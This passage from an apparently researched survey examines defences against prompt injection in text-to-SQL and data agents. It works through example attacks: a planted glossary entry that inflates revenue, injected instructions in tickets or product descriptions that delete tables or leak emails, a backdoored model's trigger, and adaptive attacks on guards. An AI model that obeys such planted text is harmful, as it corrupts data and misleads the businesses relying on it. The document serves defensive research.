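The rewriter builds this test into the query, and the database drops any result that draws on fewer than ten customers. An alternative is to record which rows contributed to each result and check them afterwards, but *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) warns that this can make a query more than 10,000 times slower. Rewriting added almost no time on average in tests on five database systems.

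The method doesn't yet cover some SQL features, such as recursive queries. It also checks one query at a time, so someone could still work out a private value by combining permitted totals. Summers and colleagues had already identified this problem.

### Limiting rows and running time

A row limit reduces how much data an attacker can take at once. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows by default, and its model receives only three when evaluating a result. With a 50-row limit, the email query would return 50 addresses, but the attacker could then ask for the next 50.

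Such a limit does not control how much work a query requires, because even an enormous join can return a single number. A time limit deals with this, and Google Cloud provides one for its restricted views. A data agent also needs a limit on the whole task, since it could run hundreds of queries that each finish within the time limit.

### LangShield

Pedro and colleagues combined several of these controls in LangShield, an extension for the LangChain framework, and tested it against the seven attacks they had developed on their job board.

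| Part | When it acts | Attacks it stopped | Average added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preloading | Before the model writes SQL | Reading other users' data | Not reported |
| Query checking | After the model writes SQL | Deleting or changing data, including through a planted job posting | 0.7 ms |
| Query rewriting | After the model writes SQL | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| LLM guard | After the database returns rows | False answers and data changes caused by a planted posting | About 0.43 s |

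Data preloading puts the user's own details in the prompt, so the model can answer simple questions without a query. This makes the prompt longer and suits only small amounts of data. The model may still write a query, so preloading gives firm protection only if the developer also removes the database account's access to the table.

Together, the four parts stopped all seven attacks. But only the guard, a second language model that inspects the returned rows, stopped a planted posting from falsifying an answer. The other parts couldn't help because that attack involves no harmful SQL.

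LangShield doesn't include database permissions, because developers have to set those up in the database, not in LangChain. Pedro and colleagues advise developers to use both LangShield and database permissions, and to give the model's account as few privileges as possible.

### Detecting attacks with another model

The guard reads the query's results before the main model does and stops the process if it finds a likely attack. It can't query the database itself. Pedro and colleagues tried three versions on 60 malicious texts written by their security analysts, and compared them with Rebuff, an open-source detector of prompt injection. The figures are the shares of attacks detected:

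| Detector | With GPT-3.5 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, given only the results | 55% | 98% |
| Guard, also given the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| Guard, given both and told to write down its thoughts first | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

They chose the third version with GPT-3.5 and made it faster by having a small classifier check each row first. The guard calls GPT-3.5 only if the classifier finds nothing. On a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts, the guard missed five (a 99.55% detection rate), and it raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results.

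These figures probably overstate how well the guard would do against a determined attacker. The larger set included reworded copies of the analysts' texts, and none of the texts were written to fool this guard. The guard is a language model reading untrusted text, and Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks might get past it. GPT-4 wrote the harmless results, which may be tidier than real ones. Even if they were typical, 150 results without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

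The delay may also be longer than reported. Pedro and colleagues give a figure of 0.43 seconds per text, but they say they timed the guard on the 60 malicious texts for a total of 64.15 seconds, which is 1.07 seconds each. The 0.43-second figure would be right for 150 texts.

Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025) describe another detector in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems* (Cambridge University Press). Their dataset, SQLShield, contains about 5,400 malicious questions and 5,100 harmless ones, each with its SQL. They used it to train two small classifiers, one for questions and one for SQL. In their system, an agent checks the question, has a model write the SQL, checks the SQL and then runs it. The two checks take about 11 and 12 milliseconds.

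Chafik and colleagues report a "70% security enhancement" over a text-to-SQL model alone. They don't define the figure, but it seems to come from their test of GPT-3.5 with 200 malicious questions. On its own, the model wrote malicious SQL for 139 of them, or 69.5%. With the classifiers in place, none of the questions reached the model, so the rate fell to zero. GPT-4 alone wrote malicious SQL for 58.5% of the questions, so the same calculation would give a lower figure for the same protection.

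The result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar attacks, because the 200 questions came from SQLShield, the collection that also supplied the training examples. More than half of SQLShield's malicious examples are normal questions with a value replaced by a classical SQL injection string, which is much easier to recognise than an instruction in ordinary business language. The first classifier also receives only the user's question, so it would not flag the sales manager's request for revenue.

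The second classifier can catch attacks that aren't visible in the question. Chafik and colleagues tested it with a model containing a backdoor. Of 300 questions with the hidden trigger, the question classifier caught only 16, but the SQL classifier flagged all 300 of the resulting queries. The complete system rejected only 290, and they don't explain why it missed the other ten. The language model that coordinates the checks may have sometimes failed to run one, whereas an ordinary program would run both every time.

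Chafik and colleagues prefer using detectors to relying on strict database rules, which they say can hinder people who need to run complex queries. That is a real drawback, but if a detector misses an attack, the query can still do anything the account permits. A detector is therefore a poor reason to leave an account with more privileges than it needs.

### How far ordinary database security goes

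The table shows how each defence would deal with the three attacks on the shop if it were the only one in place.

| Defence | Deletion | Email theft | False revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT-only filter | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read-only account | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Row-level rules for each user | Affects only rows the user may access | Returns only the customer's own address | Succeeds |
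| 50-row limit | Succeeds | Returns 50 addresses at a time | Succeeds |
| Injection detector | May be stopped | May be stopped | Probably succeeds |

Ordinary database security is arguably enough for the first two attacks, because a read-only account and row-level rules work regardless of which model the shop uses or how the attacker words the instruction. LangShield's checking and rewriting together took less than three milliseconds per query.

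Newer models may make attacks rarer still. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried prompts like those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models without success. But they didn't try to improve the prompts, and they warn against treating a model's refusals as a security guarantee.

Row-level rules do not always prevent email theft. If a planted instruction takes effect while a support manager with access to every address is using the assistant, the database will return the whole list to the assistant.

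The query that produces the false revenue figure passes nearly every control. It is a SELECT on a permitted table and returns one number. The sales manager is allowed to read all the orders, so row-level rules hide nothing. LangShield's guard wouldn't help because it inspects database rows, not glossary entries. Summers argues that "correctness is not safety", meaning that a query can answer the user's question and still break a rule. Here, the query breaks no rule but gives the wrong answer.

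The shop can't solve this by banning multiplication, because many legitimate queries use it. It might write a policy that requires revenue to equal the sum of shipped orders, but then somebody has to define revenue in advance and keep the definition where Tom can't edit it. A program could then put that definition straight into the query, instead of having the model take one from the glossary.

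## Keeping untrusted text from controlling the query

A developer can keep some untrusted text away from the model that writes the SQL. This works well for returned rows, because the query has already run by the time they arrive. If a row contains a support ticket, for example, the program can show the ticket to the user without letting any model act on it.

A glossary entry is harder to isolate because the system retrieves it to change the SQL. Example pairs pose the same problem, since the model is supposed to copy their structure.

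Telling the model to accept definitions but ignore instructions doesn't help either. "Count only shipped orders" and "multiply the total by 1.5" are both instructions for calculating revenue. They look alike and come from the same data store. Only someone who knows the shop's accounts can tell which is wrong. Isolation therefore protects mainly against untrusted text in rows and documents. The developer has to control who writes the glossaries and examples, or what form they take.

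### A SQL agent that never reads the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) looks for designs that stay secure even when the model follows injected instructions. Its rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. One of its ten case studies is an agent that answers questions by querying SQL databases and writes Python code to analyse the results and draw charts.

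In the naive design, the agent has full access to the database and can run any Python code. The model reads each result before deciding on the next step, so a planted ticket can influence the next query, as in any data agent, or the Python code. The redesign keeps database content away from every model:

```
Naive:     question -> model -> SQL -> rows -> model -> more SQL or Python
Redesign:  question -> model -> SQL and Python -> rows -> Python -> answer
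```

When the manager asks for "revenue in the north last quarter", the model writes the query and code to display the result. The database returns 62.00, and the code prints it with a label. If the manager asks for open tickets, the code lists them along with any planted instructions, but no model reads the output. On Pedro and colleagues' job board, this design would have blocked both attacks made through a job posting, including the one in which their single-query chatbot repeated a false answer.

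Error messages have to stay out of the model's prompt too, since they can contain a customer's text. A repair step could give the model only the type of error, though the model would then have less information for fixing the query.

The redesign also makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer judge whether the data answers the question or summarise tickets. Another pattern in the same work could restore part of this ability. A separate model reads each ticket and may return only yes or no to a fixed question, such as whether the customer mentions a broken lamp. Ordinary code counts the answers and gives the main model the total. A malicious ticket can then corrupt only its own answer, although an attacker who submits hundreds of tickets could still distort the count.

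The user's question can still contain an attack, and the generated Python code can still do damage, as it did in Vanna's chart feature. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend running the code in an isolated environment, but warn that even there, the analysis and charts can leak information from the database. Asking the user to approve every step would involve too many requests to be practical.

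Their case study covers attackers who control the question or the database content, but not those who control a glossary. If the shop adds retrieval to the redesigned agent, Tom's false entry reaches the prompt before the model writes anything, and the system then runs the resulting query as planned. The case study is also a design argument, with no experiment testing how the agent performs under attack.

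### Whether the redesign limits users to fixed queries

Summers and colleagues object that such design patterns restrict agents to predefined queries, so developers must predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a fair criticism of one pattern, the action selector, in which the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions. A prepared query with blanks for the region and period could answer the question about the north, but not an unexpected one about refunds by weekday.

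The SQL agent's model still writes a new query for each question, so the objection doesn't apply to it. However, the model can no longer read one result before deciding on the next query. If the manager asks why revenue in the north fell, the model can write code that finds the city with the largest fall and passes its name to a second query, without seeing the name. But it can't read in the tickets that customers are complaining about broken lamps and then decide to look up lamp orders.

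### Rules on where data may go

Summers and colleagues would let the agent write any query and rely on data flow control, the same query rewriting that can hide totals drawn from too few customers. In one of their examples, a merchant adds a line to a tea's description that tells the model to delete the users table. An agent summarising the products reads the line and follows it. Their remedy is a rule that unchecked text must not flow into a prompt.

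To enforce this, every table has a true-or-false column called `sanitized`. Anything a user or agent writes starts as false and becomes true only after a check, such as a person's approval or a test for suspicious patterns. The policy for the shop's tickets would be:

```
POLICY OVER support_tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The function `bool_and` gives true only if all the rows behind a result are marked as sanitised. Suppose the agent asks how many tickets each employee has. The system would add the last line to its query:

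```sql
SELECT assigned_to, COUNT(*)
FROM support_tickets
GROUP BY assigned_to
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

| Employee | Tickets | Checked tickets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3 | 2 | Row dropped |
| Tom | 2 | 2 | Row returned |

The database drops Dana's total because one ticket is unchecked, even though a count can't carry a customer's words into the prompt. Summers and colleagues call the policy conservative. It also lets a planted message through if the check, such as a pattern test, wrongly marks the message as sanitised.

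A later version of the system can compare a result with the rows that produced it. In Summers's example, an agent that prepares tax returns may deduct no more than half the cost of a meal. The shop could adapt this rule to revenue:

```
SOURCE orders
DIMENSION _OUTPUT_
CONSTRAINT _OUTPUT_.revenue <= SUM(orders.total)
ON FAIL KILL
```

`_OUTPUT_` stands for the query's result. If Tom's entry makes the model multiply revenue by 1.5, the orders behind the result add up to £62.00 but the query returns £93.00, so the database cancels it. If the entry instead makes the model count refunded orders as revenue, both figures are £77.50 and the query passes. The rule also depends on the result having a column called `revenue`, a name the model chooses.

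Rewriting adds little delay and can also be exact. Summers tested it on 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule about the order in which a record may change state. The rewritten queries and GPT-5.2 both blocked every invalid update and allowed every valid one, but rewriting was about 100 times faster.

Summers's tests show that the database can apply a rule exactly and with little overhead, but none of them involved malicious text, so they don't measure how many injections the rules would stop. The system also checks one query at a time, so it could lose track of a ticket that an agent copies into another table and later reads from there.

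If the glossary is in a database table, a similar policy could keep unapproved entries out of the prompt. Someone would still have to decide whether to approve Tom's entry.

### Attackers who know the defence

The redesigned SQL agent and data flow control both place the defence outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that most of the evidence for such defences comes from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Earlier defences, which relied on training the model or filtering its input, also did well on such sets. When other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve of these earlier defences, the attack success rate rose above 90% against most of them.

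The same work tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against rules about what it may do. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and performed simulated banking, messaging and office tasks. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then disguised the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step to try to make Progent widen its rules. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

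The result is encouraging, but it covers only one defence, one weak model and one kind of adapted attack, and the disguise itself may have made the agent less likely to obey. The defence also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Some gaps would remain even if such a defence worked perfectly. Somebody has to label which text is trustworthy, and a label can be wrong. Blocking actions doesn't stop a planted document from producing a misleading answer. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email asks for it. The researchers call this the "deepest open problem". A text-to-SQL system faces this problem whenever it looks up a definition that an outsider could have written.

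### What a formal proof covers

A proof can show that no attack will ever work, within its assumptions, which testing can't do. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved such results using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs compare an agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if it doesn't let an attacker distinguish any secrets that the hypothetical version wouldn't. This definition allows some disclosure. For example, if a calendar assistant's task is to send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets that information could have got it from the hypothetical version too.

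The main theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a safeguard permanently disables every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The shop could follow this rule by having the assistant run all its planned queries before it reads any tickets, then disabling its SQL and email tools as soon as it reads the first one.

Dongol also examined 25 small example agents, several of which show that timing matters. One agent read an untrusted email, lost the right to send messages, and then read a secret. The injection could still leak private data already in the agent's memory, because it could act before the agent lost that right. In another example, the user approved the use of the sending tool, and the injection used up that approval before the agent could send the intended reply. Approving the exact message prevented this leak,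 though an attacker who could observe the timing might still learn something.

The theorem assumes that each injection makes only one call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that every request goes through the safeguard. Most importantly for text-to-SQL, it assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Tom's glossary entry breaks this assumption because it shapes the query. The twin would run the same false query, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong.

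The proofs cover leaks but don't rule out deleted records or false figures. Calls in Dongol's formal language return no data, so they model SQL queries only loosely. Dongol also notes that the assumptions fail when retrieval carries memory between sessions, as a store of saved queries does.

### Control over who writes

If isolation can't tell a true definition from a false one, the company has to control what enters the store. The simplest measure is a permission check, which SQLBot lacked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, discussing a customer service chatbot, consider a store of internal documents low-risk because the company can presumably find out which employee planted a malicious text. Tracing the text to an employee requires a record of every edit and its author. Even with that record, an employee like Tom might expect a false definition to pass for a mistake.

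These measures are sensible, but there is little research on how well they work. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four works mainly about protecting the store or tracing failures back to it.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one form of admission control, a filter that withholds passages from any document missing from a list of registered files. The system answered 150 questions about British building regulations and didn't use SQL. Without the filter, and with five planted passages for each question, it gave the attacker's value instead of the correct one in 33 cases (22%). In the main configuration, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on honest questions, though a variant lost 32 percentage points.

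The filter checked where a document came from but not whether it was true, so a false statement in a registered document would have passed. He also tried checking each answer against the passages it cited. The configurations with this check stopped attacks largely by refusing to answer 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy on unpoisoned questions by up to 74 points.

The filter also had a gap. The system used a model to extract descriptions of the things mentioned in the documents and the relationships between them, but it did not record the source of each description. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the prompt through these descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and planted text could do the same.

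He therefore recommends an authenticated and logged admission process before indexing, so that unapproved text never produces descriptions. The experiment shows why filtering at retrieval can be too late, but it didn't test this earlier check. The shop's equivalent would be to review Tom's entry before the system can retrieve it or save queries based on it. The reviewer would have to know the correct definition, since a line that includes refunded orders looks reasonable.

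### Labels that record the source

A company that doesn't want to exclude every unreviewed text could label each one with its source and have the search favour trusted sources. The label has to stay with the text when the system rewrites it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) examines this with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. It reports that when texts weren't given a fixed label as they were written, an attack needed only three steps: an outsider wrote a text, the agent paraphrased it, and the agent acted on the paraphrase. With fixed labels, and a rule that only the user or several independent trusted parties could raise a text's authority, none of the 3,270 reachable states was insecure.

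Filters that look for injected instructions can miss false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory store for agents made by Karunanidhi's own company. The store held long chat histories, and the attack added three plain false statements for each of 120 questions, such as the wrong number of playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the store but cut the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test rejected none of the 360 statements, because they contained no instructions. A false definition of revenue could pass such a filter in a text-to-SQL system for the same reason.

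Aegis ranks texts by a weighted sum of similarity and trust. Leaving out the terms that don't concern the source, the formula is:

score = *a* × similarity + *b* × trust

Trust is 0.7 for internal text and 0 for untrusted text. An internal text therefore ranks higher unless the untrusted one is more similar to the question by at least 0.7*b*/*a*, where *a* is the weight on similarity and *b* is the weight on trust. With the product's default weights (*a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.15), this margin is 0.175. The planted statements repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the labels made almost no difference and accuracy was 31.7%. When trust was weighted more heavily (*a* = 0.45, *b* = 0.35), the margin rose to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

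The shop's glossary shows the difficulty. Suppose the search also covers a wiki, whose pages have the untrusted label, and Tom adds a false note on revenue there:

| Text | Similarity | Label | Default score | Heavier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.95 | Internal | 0.675 | 0.673 |
| North | 0.90 | Internal | 0.645 | 0.650 |
| Tom's note on revenue | 0.98 | Untrusted | 0.588 | 0.441 |
| Active customer | 0.76 | Internal | 0.561 | 0.587 |
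| Returns window | 0.38 | Internal | 0.333 | 0.416 |

If the system retrieves three texts, the default weights put Tom's note in the prompt. The heavier weights replace it with the irrelevant entry for active customers. They would also exclude a legitimate wiki page with the same scores as Tom's note, even if it held the only definition of a new term.

Karunanidhi found the same problem on a larger scale. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, heavier weighting pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% with no attacker involved. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that comes from untrusted sources, but hasn't built or tested this. A limit may also be too weak for a glossary, where one false definition can change the SQL.

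### Definitions that a program compiles

A stricter approach changes the form of the definition. Many companies keep a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes as a formal mapping from business terms to the tables and columns of the database. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) distinguishes two forms. One is a document that goes into the model's prompt, much like a glossary. The other is a set of typed definitions that a program turns into SQL by fixed rules. The shop's typed definition might look like this:

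```
metric: revenue
description: value of shipped orders
expression: SUM(orders.total)
filter: orders.status = 'shipped'
```

To answer the manager's question, the model only fills in a short form:

```
metric: revenue
region: north
period: 2026-Q1
```

The program then writes the SQL from the expression and the filter. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system in which the model can't name a table, a column, a join or any fragment of SQL. If Tom adds "multiply by 1.5" to the description, the model may read it but can't add the multiplication to the query. The expression and filter need the same protection as program code, because anyone who can edit them can change every revenue figure directly. The model that phrases the answer shouldn't see the description, or it might multiply the £62.00 itself.

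Some free text usually remains. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), each item has an expression for the compiler and a description that the model reads when choosing between items. Suppose the shop also has a metric called `gross_orders`, which includes refunds. Tom could rewrite its description to say that it is now the official measure of revenue, and the model might choose it and report £77.50. He could make the model choose the wrong approved metric, but he couldn't make it invent a new calculation.

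Putting approved definitions in the prompt is much weaker than enforcing them. *GROUND* (2026) tested the prompt-only approach and found that the models applied the metrics perfectly but broke row-level security rules on 35–47% of questions. It argues that the semantic layer should control the SQL, not just inform the model.

Typed definitions can also make answers more accurate. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* cites a 2026 study by dbt, a company that makes data tools, which reported 72.7% accuracy with its semantic layer and 64.5% with direct text-to-SQL. Neither this comparison nor the figures from *GROUND* measure resistance to planted text. The protection against Tom's multiplication follows from the design, but the danger from misleading descriptions remains unmeasured.

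In dbt's study, the semantic layer couldn't answer questions outside the scope of its definitions. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) explains that a person has to write each typed metric in advance, while prose descriptions can help with any question in the domain. Summers and colleagues' objection to predefined queries is therefore much stronger against the semantic layer than against the SQL agent. The shop could use typed definitions for the figures it reports regularly and let the model write SQL from the glossary for everything else. Tom's best targets would then be the terms that don't yet have typed definitions.
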